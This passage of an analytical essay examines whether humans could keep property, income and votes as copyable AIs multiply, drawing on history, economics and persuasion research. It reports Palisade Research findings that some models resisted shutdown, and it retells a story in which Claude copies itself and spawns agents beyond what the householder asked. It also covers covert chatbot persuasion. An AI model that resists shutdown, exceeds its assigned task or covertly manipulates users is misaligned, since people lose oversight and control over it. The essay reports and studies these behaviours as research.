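Some groups have kept a great deal of property for generations after losing power, so the dispossessions described above were not inevitable. But most of these groups still had votes, powerful relatives, or something useful to offer. India's princes came closest to depending on a promise alone, and the constitutional guarantee of their income lasted less than twenty-two years.

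### Europe's landed aristocracy

Before industrialisation, landowning families held most of Europe's wealth and ran most of its governments. Within a century or two they had lost most of their economic and political importance, even in countries that had no revolution. They had the kind of capital that factories, canals and railways needed, but most of the growth came from new firms and industries, and a landowner could not easily buy a share in all of them. Landlords also could not charge enough rent to capture the profits, because a factory owner knew much better than they did what a site was worth. Some critics expect the same decline for people who live off their property in an AI economy.

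British history supports this account of how landowners lost their relative position, but the decline started late. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates it from about 1880, a century after industrialisation began. Until then, growth had made many landowners richer, because towns spread over their fields and mining companies paid them royalties. In the 1870s a few thousand families still owned most of the country's land. Then cheap American grain pushed down farm rents, and in 1884 Parliament extended the vote to most men.

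A group can grow richer even as its share of the economy shrinks. A fortune that grows by 2 percent a year in an economy that grows by 4 percent will be seven times as large after a century, but its share of the economy will have fallen by about 86 percent.

Some families became poorer, partly because of tax. Britain's estate duty had a top rate of 8 percent in 1894, 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. At 40 percent, a fortune that did not grow would shrink to about 22 percent after three inheritances. But many owners avoided the duty by giving property away well before they died. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, after rejecting a budget that taxed land values, yet Parliament repealed those land taxes in 1920. The Grosvenor family, which owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, is still one of the richest in Britain.

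British landowners lost power slowly enough to sell land and buy shares while they still had allies in government. They also married into business families, and successful businessmen bought country estates. A law confiscating estates would therefore have alarmed many of the newly rich, as Assadi's argument predicts. Where power changed hands suddenly, as in Russia in 1917 and eastern Germany in 1945, large landowners lost their estates without compensation. Ireland's landlords did better because, after years of rent strikes, the British government lent tenants the money to buy them out while landowners still had a lot of influence in Parliament.

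AIs and people could own the same kinds of shares, so that part of the aristocrats' protection might carry over. The protection they got from marriage would not, and whether people lost power as slowly as the aristocrats did would depend on how fast AI improved.

### India's princes

In the 1840s and 1850s the British annexed several Indian states, including some whose rulers had died without a natural male heir. Some of the dispossessed joined the rebellion of 1857. Afterwards Britain stopped annexing states and promised to respect the remaining princes' rights, and most of them kept their titles and revenues for another ninety years. This is one of the better cases for the defenders, because a much stronger power had learned that taking from some rulers could turn others into enemies. But the princes were also useful to Britain, because they governed their states at little cost to it and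 about fifty of them kept troops that the British could call on in the world wars.

Independent India had to absorb more than 500 princely states. Each ruler gave up the state's government and income in return for a yearly payment called a privy purse (Geographic Insights, 2021). The payment was a percentage of the state's revenue. The percentage fell as revenue rose, to 7.5 percent of anything above 500,000 rupees a year, and the payment was capped at 1 million rupees for all but six states. One nawab's agreement gave him 700,000 rupees a year and let his family keep its titles (Supreme Court of India, 2019).

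The promise was about as strong as law could make it. In *Article 291 Privy purse sums of Rulers*, the 1950 constitution exempted the payments from income tax and charged them to the government's main fund, so Parliament did not have to approve the money each year.

Several princes then joined an opposition party that defeated candidates of the ruling Congress party in the 1967 election, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi took up abolition of the purses as a popular cause. A bill to amend the constitution passed the lower house but failed in the upper house on 5 September 1970. The next day the president issued orders that withdrew recognition of the princes as rulers, such as the one-sentence order for the ruler of Gwalior reproduced in the legal database Casemine. These orders stopped the payments at once.

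The Supreme Court struck these orders down in December. The record of the Lok Sabha (1970) shows that some members shouted "Shame, shame!" when the news reached the lower house. But Gandhi won a large majority in the 1971 election, and this time the amendment passed. The *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (Gazette of India, 1971) abolished the purses and all rights and obligations connected with them.

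Some of the princes' heirs argued in court that the purses were the price India had agreed to pay for their states. Five judges of the Supreme Court of India unanimously rejected their case in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993). The majority held that a moral obligation could not be turned into a legal one. Justice Mohan, concurring, accepted that breaking the guarantee might undo "a just quid pro quo", but thought such a guarantee "can always be revoked in public interest".

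The princes could not respond by taking their states back. People who handed power to AIs in return for a guaranteed income would have the same problem.

Their private property lasted longer than the payments. In a 1969 judgment published by Indian Kanoon, the Supreme Court held that a privy purse was not private property that a ruler inherited. Many princely families kept palaces and land after 1971, although taxes and limits on landholding reduced their estates, and the 2019 case was over who should inherit the nawab's estate. The princes held this property under much the same law as other rich Indians, so taking it would have worried more people than ending a privilege that only princes enjoyed. They could also vote and stand for election. The ruler of Gwalior whom the president derecognised in 1970 later became a minister in a Congress government.

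If AIs behaved similarly, people would be safer owning shares of the kind that AIs owned than relying on an income reserved for humans.

### Pensioners

Patel compares future humans to pensioners, whose income is of this second kind. He says taxpayers pay because the alternatives are worse, though he accepts that a tax rate of 99 percent might change that. This explains why each worker obeys the law, but not why workers don't vote to end the transfers, even though they outnumber pensioners.

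One reason workers keep paying for pensions is that many would have to support their own parents if pensions stopped, so a pension partly insures the worker who pays for it. AIs would have no elderly human parents to support. Developers might train AIs to care about people, but Patel offers his comparison as an alternative to relying on AIs' love for humanity.

Another reason is that pensioners vote. Older Americans turn out at much higher rates than young ones, and politicians who threaten their benefits tend to lose support. Voting would protect people only while human votes still decided who governed.

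Most workers also expect to grow old and need the same pension. Assadi argues that an AI might similarly expect to become obsolete. But an AI that wanted to protect its retirement could support a rule that everyone keeps their savings and still vote against paying pensions to humans. Fear of obsolescence therefore gives AIs a better reason to respect people's property than to keep paying them an income from taxes.

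American pensioners have less legal protection than many of them probably assume. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant who had paid into Social Security for nineteen years, lost his pension after the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension and ruled that workers have no property right in their future benefits. Pensioners as a group are safe mainly because they have political support, which Nestor lacked.

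Hanson's earlier version of the comparison, on Overcoming Bias, uses people who retire abroad. It is closer to the situation people would face, because such retirees often have no relatives in their new country and cannot vote in its national elections. British pensioners in Spain still own houses quite safely, but they bring in money from Britain, which gives Spaniards a reason to welcome them. AIs would not have that reason to welcome people living on rents and dividends from an AI economy, because those people would be spending money that the AIs had paid them.

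A more general version of this defence appears in the online discussion *There is ample opportunity for peaceful and mutually beneficial trade with AIs*. One participant points out that every individual already depends on the law for protection from a far more powerful society. This is true, but Filan's reply about Alaska applies here too, since most individuals are in much the same position as their neighbours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that people did not respect the property rights of dodos, or even of humans from other cultures. Dodos are a poor comparison because they never owned anything under human law, but the example of other cultures is harder to dismiss.

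### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group who avoid much modern technology, have kept their farms and way of life in the middle of a far richer society. Gamma Interface's blog post *You can always choose the buggy* (2026) suggests that they survive because they are harmless and have very cohesive communities. That explanation is plausible, and the Amish case shows that a group can fall far behind in technology without losing its land.

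But the Amish sell food, furniture and building work to their neighbours, and pay most taxes. They are also citizens, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Their example is better evidence that people could live simply among AIs than that they could live without producing anything AIs wanted.

### Trade and riots in Indian towns

Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, studied whether towns where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other in the Middle Ages were more peaceful centuries later. Salib and Goldstein cite this research.

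From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean. The pilgrimage to Mecca brought merchants together in a huge textile market that was closed to Hindus, so Hindus in Indian ports had good reason to keep Muslim traders in town. Jha compared 59 medieval ports with 476 other towns, using records of riots between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had broken Muslim control of the trade.

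| | Medieval ports | Natural harbours that did not become medieval ports | All other towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one Hindu-Muslim riot | 10% | 17% | 42% |
| Average number of riots per town | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which would usually make riots more likely. Jha estimated that ports had about a fifth as many riots as other towns, after allowing for geography and political history in the 248 towns with complete data. The difference shrank after independence, but between 1950 and 1995 the ports still had fewer than half as many riots as similar towns.

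Traders might have chosen towns that were already peaceful. To check this, Jha used inlets on the medieval coastline, which made a town more likely to become a port but probably had no other effect on its religious relations. The results mostly still showed that ports were more peaceful, but they were imprecise, and several could easily have arisen by chance. More convincingly, the thirteen ports that had silted up by 1901 were about as peaceful as the rest, so modern shipping does not explain the difference.

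Trade alone did not have this effect. Ports of the colonial period were no more peaceful than other towns, and towns on inland trade routes seem to have had more riots. Hindu merchants could copy a Muslim trading network on land by dividing a long route into short stages, but they could not do this at sea. Nor could anyone seize a network of contacts by force. Jha concludes that trade protects a minority over the long run when others can neither copy nor steal what the minority offers, and when the minority shares the gains. In the ports, the gains were shared because any Muslim could enter the trade and competition kept prices down.

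Minorities without these advantages were often attacked. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492. Jha suggests this was partly because Jewish converts to Christianity could by then do the administrative work that Spanish rulers had relied on Jews to do. Jha also warns that minorities whose usefulness comes from land, machines or other physical capital may be targets of violence, even if they do not compete with the majority.

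This helps the critics more than it helps Salib and Goldstein. AIs would be able to copy human skills and seize the land and machines that people owned. Jha's findings are better evidence that people would tolerate AIs, since AIs would offer services that people could not replace. The host of the podcast Rocking Our Priors, in *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, adds another of Jha's conditions, that the weaker group should be able to credibly threaten to stop working or leave. Muslim merchants could sail to another port, but people who had stopped working would have no work to withhold and perhaps nowhere to go.

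Defenders can answer that the peace lasted for more than two centuries after the Muslim advantage ended. Traders in the ports had set up joint businesses and other institutions for sharing wealth and settling disputes, and some of these survived. During the 2002 Gujarat riots, violence was 25 percentage points less likely in former medieval ports than in similar towns. If people and AIs built such institutions while they still needed each other, the institutions might also survive after that need ended.

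But Muslims in the old ports were still trading. In a 2005 survey, they made up about 18 percent of those towns' population and nearly 40 percent of the small traders. Some communities had found new specialities when the old one disappeared. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a long history in the port of Surat, moved into businesses that many Hindus traditionally avoided, such as hardware.

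## Would growing AI populations price people out of land and energy?

AIs could also leave people destitute without taking anything from them. If AIs multiplied freely and worked for little more than the cost of their electricity, wages would fall while land and energy became more expensive. People who owned enough land or energy would get richer, but people with only their work to sell might be unable to buy food. How bad this would be depends mainly on how many people own something scarce and whether their property rights are enforced.

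### Malthus's argument applied to software

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the poor could never permanently escape poverty. As Bostrom (2009) summarises it, when their condition improved, more of their children survived, the population outgrew the food supply, and hunger pushed most people back to a bare living. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that because the amount of land was fixed, each extra worker added less to the harvest than the one before, and the population grew until a worker produced only enough to survive. Land was then far more valuable relative to labour than it is today.

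Rich countries escaped subsistence wages because technology and machinery improved faster than people had children. But software can multiply much faster than people. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out the consequences for uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and will agree to be copied if the copy's life seems worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Even a few such uploads would bring wages down, because they would keep copying themselves until contract lawyers earned the least that any of them would accept. Many of the world's contract lawyers might then be copies of one person.

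Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage for each job must fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of the training cost and whatever it takes to get two good workers to compete. A $10 million training bill spread over a million copies adds only $10 to each. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated minds that work most of the time for near-subsistence wages, while humans live comfortably on its margins. An Econlib discussion of the book calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans but says it fits minds that people can copy like software.

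Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the argument to digital minds in general, not just uploads. Manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. This could happen even if the AIs don't want copies of themselves, because a company or an investor could pay for the copies.

Hanson pointed out that a family of AI copies might limit its own numbers to keep up the price of its work, much as software companies charge more for a copy than it costs to make. This would work only until a rival AI could do the same job.

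### An owner and a worker

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that human wages can stay the same as AI workers are copied, if factories and machines multiply as fast. Wages fall when production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, and the owners of that resource then receive all the gains. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also counts minerals and sunlight as fixed resources, and finds that a fixed resource makes wages start to fall at an earlier stage of automation.

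Suppose an economy has a fixed supply of 1,000 units of energy a year. Carol owns 10 units, Dan owns none and AIs own the rest. Each person needs one unit a year to grow food and heat a home. Each AI needs a tenth of a unit a year to run, and factories use what remains. Carol, Dan and the AIs are equally good workers, and hardware is free. Yearly output in dollars is 20,000 × √(workers × energy used in factories), so half the value of what the factories make goes to workers and half to owners of energy.

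| | 98 AIs | 998 AIs | 4,989 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage of any worker | $31,400 | $9,500 | $3,200 |
| Price of one unit of energy | $3,200 | $10,600 | $31,600 |
| Cost of running one AI | $320 | $1,060 | $3,200 |
| Dan's position after buying one unit | $28,300 left | $1,100 short | $28,500 short |
| Carol's income from selling nine units | $28,600 | $95,000 | $284,600 |

Copying stops at 4,989 AIs because another one would earn no more than its power costs. By then the economy is five times as large as it was with 98 AIs, and Carol earns ten times as much from her energy. Dan's wage used to buy almost ten units of energy and now buys a tenth of one. He already couldn't support himself when there were 998 AIs, although each new AI still earned about nine times what it cost to run.

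Carol is safe only while she keeps her energy. If she had sold all ten units at the start, for a price based on what they then earned, and invested the money at the same rate of return, she would have an income of about $31,800 a year. In the last column, one unit of energy would cost nearly all of that income.

Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people would be tempted to sell their resources to AIs. People may be less patient than AIs, and AIs may be able to earn more from a resource and so offer more for it. They suggest limits on selling to AIs and permanent rights for people to some energy, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Another option is an income that rises with the price of energy and land. History gives some reason for caution about both. Limits on sale did not stop American officials from leasing out Indians' plots on poor terms, and an income set by law depends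 on the government keeping its promise, like the one India made to its princes.

Most people today live mainly on wages, so they start out closer to Dan than to Carol. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the online reading group *Superintelligence 18*, describes a future in which most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". The group's host thought this not especially likely, arguing that humans with some investments would do quite well if they did not lose too much of their property to theft or trickery and did not themselves multiply too fast. The example supports the host's view for people like Carol, but it offers no reassurance for people who have no investments when wages fall.

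Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, argues that the outcome depends on who owns the fixed resources. If people own them all, AIs earn just enough to maintain themselves and could be described as "emancipated but broke". If AIs own them, they can run a prosperous economy entirely for one another. Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers.

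As AIs become ever more productive, human wages and numbers in Korinek's model dwindle towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- People keep all the income from fixed resources, which Korinek equates with AIs having no property rights.
- AIs have no use for the resources that people live on.
- AIs need something that only human labour can provide.

Assadi's market integration drops the first condition by letting AIs buy land and shares. Superintelligence would probably remove the last condition. That leaves the hope that AIs will want different things than people do, which seems reasonable for farmland in the near future but much less so for energy.

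### How owners could lose their share

Even if people began with all the world's wealth, their share could shrink through ordinary business. Suppose 1 percent of people's remaining share passes to AIs in each round of investment. People would hold 37 percent after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. A round is roughly the time new industries take to displace old ones, so faster growth would shrink people's share sooner.

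AIs could gain this 1 percent by saving part of their wages, or by making good deals with human investors who don't understand the new businesses. Critics who make this argument think the AIs' actual share would be much larger, because established owners have never captured close to 99 percent of the value created by a new industry.

The calculation assumes that wealth moves only from people to AIs. If AIs also lost 1 percent of their share to people each round, each side would eventually hold half. The calculation also fits awkwardly with Malthus's argument, since AIs that earn only their running costs have nothing to save. Most of the dilution would therefore have to happen early, while capable AIs were still scarce and well paid, or come from AIs that already owned property.

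Roko's advice to buy index funds is meant to solve this problem, but index funds hold only publicly listed companies. Suppose a fund owns 10 percent of every listed company, or $10 billion out of $100 billion. AIs then build a private company worth $25 billion using hardly any outside money, and list it. The fund now owns $10 billion out of $125 billion, or 8 percent. Its share of the market has fallen by a fifth, even though nobody cheated it and its holdings kept their value. It can buy shares in the new company, but only at full price and by selling something else.

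Europe's landowners had similar trouble buying into new industries. The problem would be worse if the economy changed so fast that a company could become dominant before outsiders had heard of it. Humans could reduce the loss by investing in private companies early, perhaps with help from loyal AIs, if the founders needed money from humans.

Land and energy holdings are harder to dilute because new companies can't make more land. But an owner still has to guess which scarce things will stay valuable. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that a fixed stock of computing hardware can lose almost all its rental value if chips become productive enough to satisfy demand. The hardware keeps its value only if computing capacity still limits how much people can buy.

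Song also shows that automation does not always push up the price of scarce things, so landowners would not necessarily get rich. If the price of films halves and people watch four times as many, they spend twice as much on films and have less left to spend on land. In Song's model, land becomes more expensive only if total spending on the automated good falls. But the model keeps the number of buyers fixed and assumes that making the automated good takes no land. A growing population of AIs that all needed space and power would be much more likely to drive up the price of both.

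### Getting richer with a smaller share

The usual reply to dilution is that people could still grow richer while their share shrank. If the economy grew by 5 percent each round, people would be about 48 times as rich after 100 rounds, even if they lost 1 percent of their share each round.

Shulman and Bostrom go much further. They compare giving all resources to humans with giving 99.99 percent to digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans, and suggest that ordinary people might find the second option at least 90 percent as good. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before humans' 0.01 percent matched today's total output, which would take about 97 years at 10 percent annual growth.

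This works for things that AIs can make more of, such as medicine, clothes and entertainment, but not for a resource in fixed supply. People have to bid against AIs for that resource, so how much they get depends on how much they can spend compared with everyone else. If people hold 1 percent of the wealth and spend the same fraction of it on energy as AIs do, they get 1 percent of the energy, however much else they can buy.

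A 1 percent share might be plenty for people, since Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that humans use about 0.1 percent of the energy Earth receives from the sun. If AIs captured all of that energy and people lost 1 percent of their share each round, people could still afford as much energy as they use now for almost 700 rounds.

Land would run short much sooner. People farm more than a third of the world's land, counting pasture, and their share would fall below a third after about 110 rounds. They would then have to grow food on less land, perhaps indoors. That would be feasible if energy were cheap enough, so the danger is greatest if land and energy become expensive together.

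The human population could shrink without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people might decide they could not afford enough children, given the price of the space and education they wanted for them. This could happen even under a legal order that respected every human's property rights.

### New energy, new technology and space

Barnett, who defends freedom for AIs, accepts much of the argument about wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he puts the chance of human wages falling below what people need to survive at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He stresses that this forecast covers only wages, and that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

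Barnett thinks wages might rise for many years first, because AIs would also invent things that made all workers more productive. Wages rose this way after the Industrial Revolution, when innovation outpaced population growth. But he doubts this could continue forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, more AIs would again mean lower wages, and the floor would be the cost of an AI's energy rather than a human's food.

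New energy would also help for a while. If people use 0.1 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, energy use could double about ten times before reaching that limit. An AI population that doubled every year would get there in about a decade. If people use only 0.01 percent, it would take just over three years longer.

Space offers vastly more land and energy, but AIs would have to travel to reach them. A commenter on Hanson's post *Ems Like Alters?* notes that when a population spreads out in all directions, its resources grow at most in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. With such growth, the annual rate of increase falls to 1 percent after 300 years and 0.1 percent after 3,000. A population that can double in a year would quickly catch up with its resources, unless something other than scarcity limited its numbers.

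Expansion might still take pressure off Earth if AIs found it cheaper to build in space than to buy out human landowners. The blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts that land on Earth will rise sharply in value as populations spread through the universe, because its supply is fixed. That would benefit landowners and hurt renters.

Human property titles would also cover only a tiny part of what could be owned. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that the vast majority of resources, even within the solar system, are in space, where current property arrangements provide no stable framework. They think one could plausibly argue that humanity should control a substantial share of all accessible resources, perhaps 10 percent. People would probably have to secure such a claim before AIs reached the resources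 in space.

### Limits on copying

Governments could also restrict copying. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect governments would quickly limit reproduction to keep the welfare system from going bankrupt. They think similar limits on digital minds might be just as acceptable. Whoever creates a digital mind might have to post a bond large enough to support it, or the government might issue a fixed number of permits.

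A bond would protect public funds. In the example, paying Dan the $28,500 he lacks would take less than 0.1 percent of the value of the economy's energy. If every AI had a right to the same payment, the payments would total more than four times the economy's output. This is why Bostrom and Shulman say that a basic income would require limits on AI reproduction in the short run. A participant in the reading group suggested treating an original and all its copies as one unit with one basic income, so that copying would not create new claims. Others asked what would happen when copies grew apart and wanted to leave the unit. Copying raises a similar problem for elections.

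But a bond would not protect Dan's wages. All 4,989 AIs in the example earn enough to support themselves, so each could post a bond. Only a cap on the number of AIs or a tax on copies would keep them from bidding up the price of energy.

Capping the number of AIs at 98 would keep Dan's wage at $31,400, but Carol would lose about $256,000 a year in energy sales, and the economy would be a fifth as large as it could be. Human owners like Carol would therefore have good reason to side with AIs against human workers. Letting the AIs multiply and taxing energy to support Dan would be far cheaper, but he would depend on those in power being willing to keep paying him.

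Hanson preferred to tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He acknowledged that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich, if each copy is counted separately. He also thought especially heavy taxes might be unwise, because uploads that felt shut out of society would be more likely to rebel.

Any limit would be hard to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers. Hanson expected that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow what the others had banned. That country could grow much faster than its neighbours. Its AIs could then use their earnings to buy land and energy in the countries that had kept the limit, unless those countries also barred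 foreign AIs from buying them.

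## What happens to elections when voters can be copied?

Humans could lose control of the government through copying, even if land and energy stayed cheap. A country might want to give every member an equal vote, let members reproduce as they please, and guarantee humans a lasting say in government. If some of its members can copy themselves, it can have any two of these but not all three. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

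Suppose a country has 250 million human voters and gives the vote to one million AIs, whose number then doubles every six months.

| Years after AIs get the vote | AI voters | People's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 99.6% |
| 2 | 16 million | 94% |
| 4 | 256 million | 49% |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 6% |

AIs that voted together would decide elections well before the fourth year. If people split 52 to 48, the winning side leads by 10 million votes, and after about twenty months there would be enough AIs to match that lead. Slower copying would delay an AI majority but not prevent it. At 10 percent growth a year, it would take about 58 years.

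People could often hold the deciding votes if AIs disagreed with one another as much as people do, but copies of one mind will probably agree more. Whoever pays for the copies, human or AI, can also pick a mind that shares their views. If it cost $100 to make a copy and run it long enough to vote, 10 million votes would cost $1 billion. Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

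They also point out that, under ordinary democratic principles, a huge digital majority would be entitled to control welfare payments and the system of property rights. It could pass a ruinous land tax without any human votes.

### What counts as one voter?

An election needs a list of voters, and nobody knows how to draw one up for AIs. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story in which a householder lets Claude speed up the home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a group of cheaper agents. When the FBI asks about a break-in three months later, those agents no longer exist. An election official would have to decide whether the Claudes had one vote or eighteen, and whether the vanished agents ever had any.

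Giving one vote to each model would make millions of running copies with different memories and tasks share it, and would reward a developer for releasing many slightly different models. If each running copy had a vote instead, someone could create a million voters the day before an election and delete them the day after.

A third possibility is one vote for each A-corp, the human-owned, AI-run company that *How to Count AIs* proposes. Treating each A-corp as a single agent works much better in court than it would in an election. The AIs in an A-corp depend on its money and computing power, so they have good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. The company should then act like a single agent, and a court can punish it by taking its assets. But if each company had a vote, the same AIs would gain votes by splitting into a thousand companies.

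*How to Count AIs* argues that the law should group AIs by their goals. It imagines twins who are both content as long as either one gets what she wants. Punishing only one would deter neither, so the law should treat them as a single agent. A similar rule for elections would give AIs with the same goals one vote between them, so they would gain nothing by copying themselves. However, two people who agree about everything still get a vote each. AIs could also gain extra votes by pretending to have different goals, since outsiders can only infer their goals from how they behave.

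Even a model's attitude to its own copies may vary. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. This suggests that they put some value on their copies' survival. An online reply to Bostrom and Shulman, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, objects that they adapt human-rights ideas to AIs without noticing that the categories behind those ideas may not fit. "One person" seems to be a category that may not fit AIs that can be copied.

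### Property without votes

The simplest answer is to give AIs a status like that of companies, which can own property but not vote. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. Companies are fictional persons, which exist because the law creates them, whereas the law only recognises human beings, who exist anyway. International lawyers call this recognition legal identity, and it automatically brings basic rights such as freedom of speech and freedom from slavery. AIs with a company's status could trade and sue but would lack those rights. They would also be less secure, because lawmakers can abolish a fictional person.

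Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should vote, but would deny them rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep secrets. The limit on copying matters most for elections, because AIs that could not multiply freely could vote without outvoting everyone else. Salib and Goldstein oppose secrecy partly because wars are more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength. Less secrecy would also help with elections, since officials would need to inspect computers to enforce a limit on copies.

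If AIs had no vote, their property would depend on the restraint of human voters. The foreign companies and resident non-citizens whom Salib and Goldstein cite as reassurance usually own only a small part of a country's wealth. If AIs owned 10 percent of all wealth, taking a tenth of their share and giving it to people would make people about 1 percent richer. If AIs owned 90 percent, the same levy would make people 90 percent richer. Voters would then be far more tempted to impose it, and the AIs would have far more money to resist it with.

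Something like this happened in the South African Republic, a Boer state where prospectors found gold in 1886. Foreigners, mostly British, soon owned most of the mines and paid most of the taxes. The Boers feared being outvoted, and in 1890 they made newcomers wait fourteen years for the full vote. They did not confiscate the mines. Even so, some mine owners helped finance an armed raid in 1895 to bring down the government. The raid failed, but Britain took up the foreigners' demand for votes, went to war in 1899 and annexed the country.

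Historians disagree about how much the vote mattered to Britain compared with gold and regional power. Still, the owners who couldn't vote kept their property when the voters lost their state. AIs would have no empire to support them, though superintelligent AIs might not need one.

### Giving AIs a limited vote

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. A million AIs would then have a million votes between them, or 0.4 percent of the total in the example, however often they copied themselves. But it would be hard to decide what counts as a duplicate. An AI that changed each copy slightly could claim that the copies were all new voters.

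A country could avoid this by fixing the AIs' combined share of the vote, for instance at 20 percent. AI votes could then never outnumber human votes, but people might often need the AIs' support to win. If the AIs voted together, they could decide any election in which the margin among human voters was under 25 percentage points, as it has been in almost every American presidential election.

A cap on the number of AI voters would keep all votes equal. With a cap of 25 million, AIs would have 9 percent of the vote. But they could use those votes to support candidates who promised to raise the cap. Requiring a bond for each new mind would protect elections less, because a rich sponsor could pay it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving illegally made copies less political power than similar minds have, so that nobody gains by making them. They hold that how a mind came into existence does not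 affect its moral status, but that equal status does not always require equal treatment.

Separate chambers look more promising. If people elected one chamber and AIs the other, and every law had to pass both, copying an AI would dilute only the votes of other AIs. Nobody would have to settle how many AI votes should equal one human vote. People could block a new land tax, but they could not secure an income that rose with the price of energy unless the AI chamber agreed. The arrangement would therefore do much more to protect people who owned enough to live on than people who needed help.

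A human chamber would also have to keep its powers after people had lost most of their economic importance. Britain's landowners, in a similar position, could not keep the House of Lords' veto over most laws. The Boers instead gave the newcomers, naturalised foreigners, a second chamber that the first could overrule, but this did not satisfy the foreigners.

Bostrom and Shulman think AIs could make such arrangements last, because engineers could build AIs to enforce a constitution and then copy those AIs exactly. They warn that a treaty enforced this way could fail if one side hid a loophole that the other could not detect. In a treaty between humans and superintelligent AIs, the humans would be more likely to miss such a loophole.

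Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of AIs that want to protect humans and that design their successors to want the same. Equal votes and free copying would then not harm people. But people would be relying on the AIs' goodwill, and whoever designed the first generation would have made the real choice.

### Influence without a vote

If the vote were reserved for humans, they could use it to restrain AIs. *How to Count AIs* suggests barring AIs from critical sectors or tying the size of an A-corp to its record. Voting would work as a restraint only if AIs did not decide how people vote. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AIs to invest in political influence. Stopping AIs from influencing people in conversation would be harder, because people want to talk to them.

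AIs are already very good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for success. In text conversations, they moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AIs moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by 21 pence.

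Five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would matter less in an election, because a campaign could hold its conversations in the last few weeks before the vote.

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation with someone trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from no change. A single openly persuasive conversation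 shifted support by 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention of it, even though the researchers had chosen a topic they expected to come up often and added features to encourage it. Users who had more than twice as many of these conversations were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

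This is good evidence that a company could not easily swing an election by giving today's chatbots a secret instruction, but weaker evidence about AIs with political aims of their own. Velez and colleagues point out that their instruction was deliberately restrained and that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Users who dislike a biased chatbot can switch to another, but that would not help if all chatbots leaned the same way, as they might on whether AIs should be allowed to vote.

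Small effects can also add up across a large electorate. If 1 percent of 250 million voters switched from one side to the other, the margin would move by 5 million votes, as much as if someone had created 5 million AI voters to support that side. An effect of 21 points would move it by 105 million, but only if every voter had the conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections and voting.

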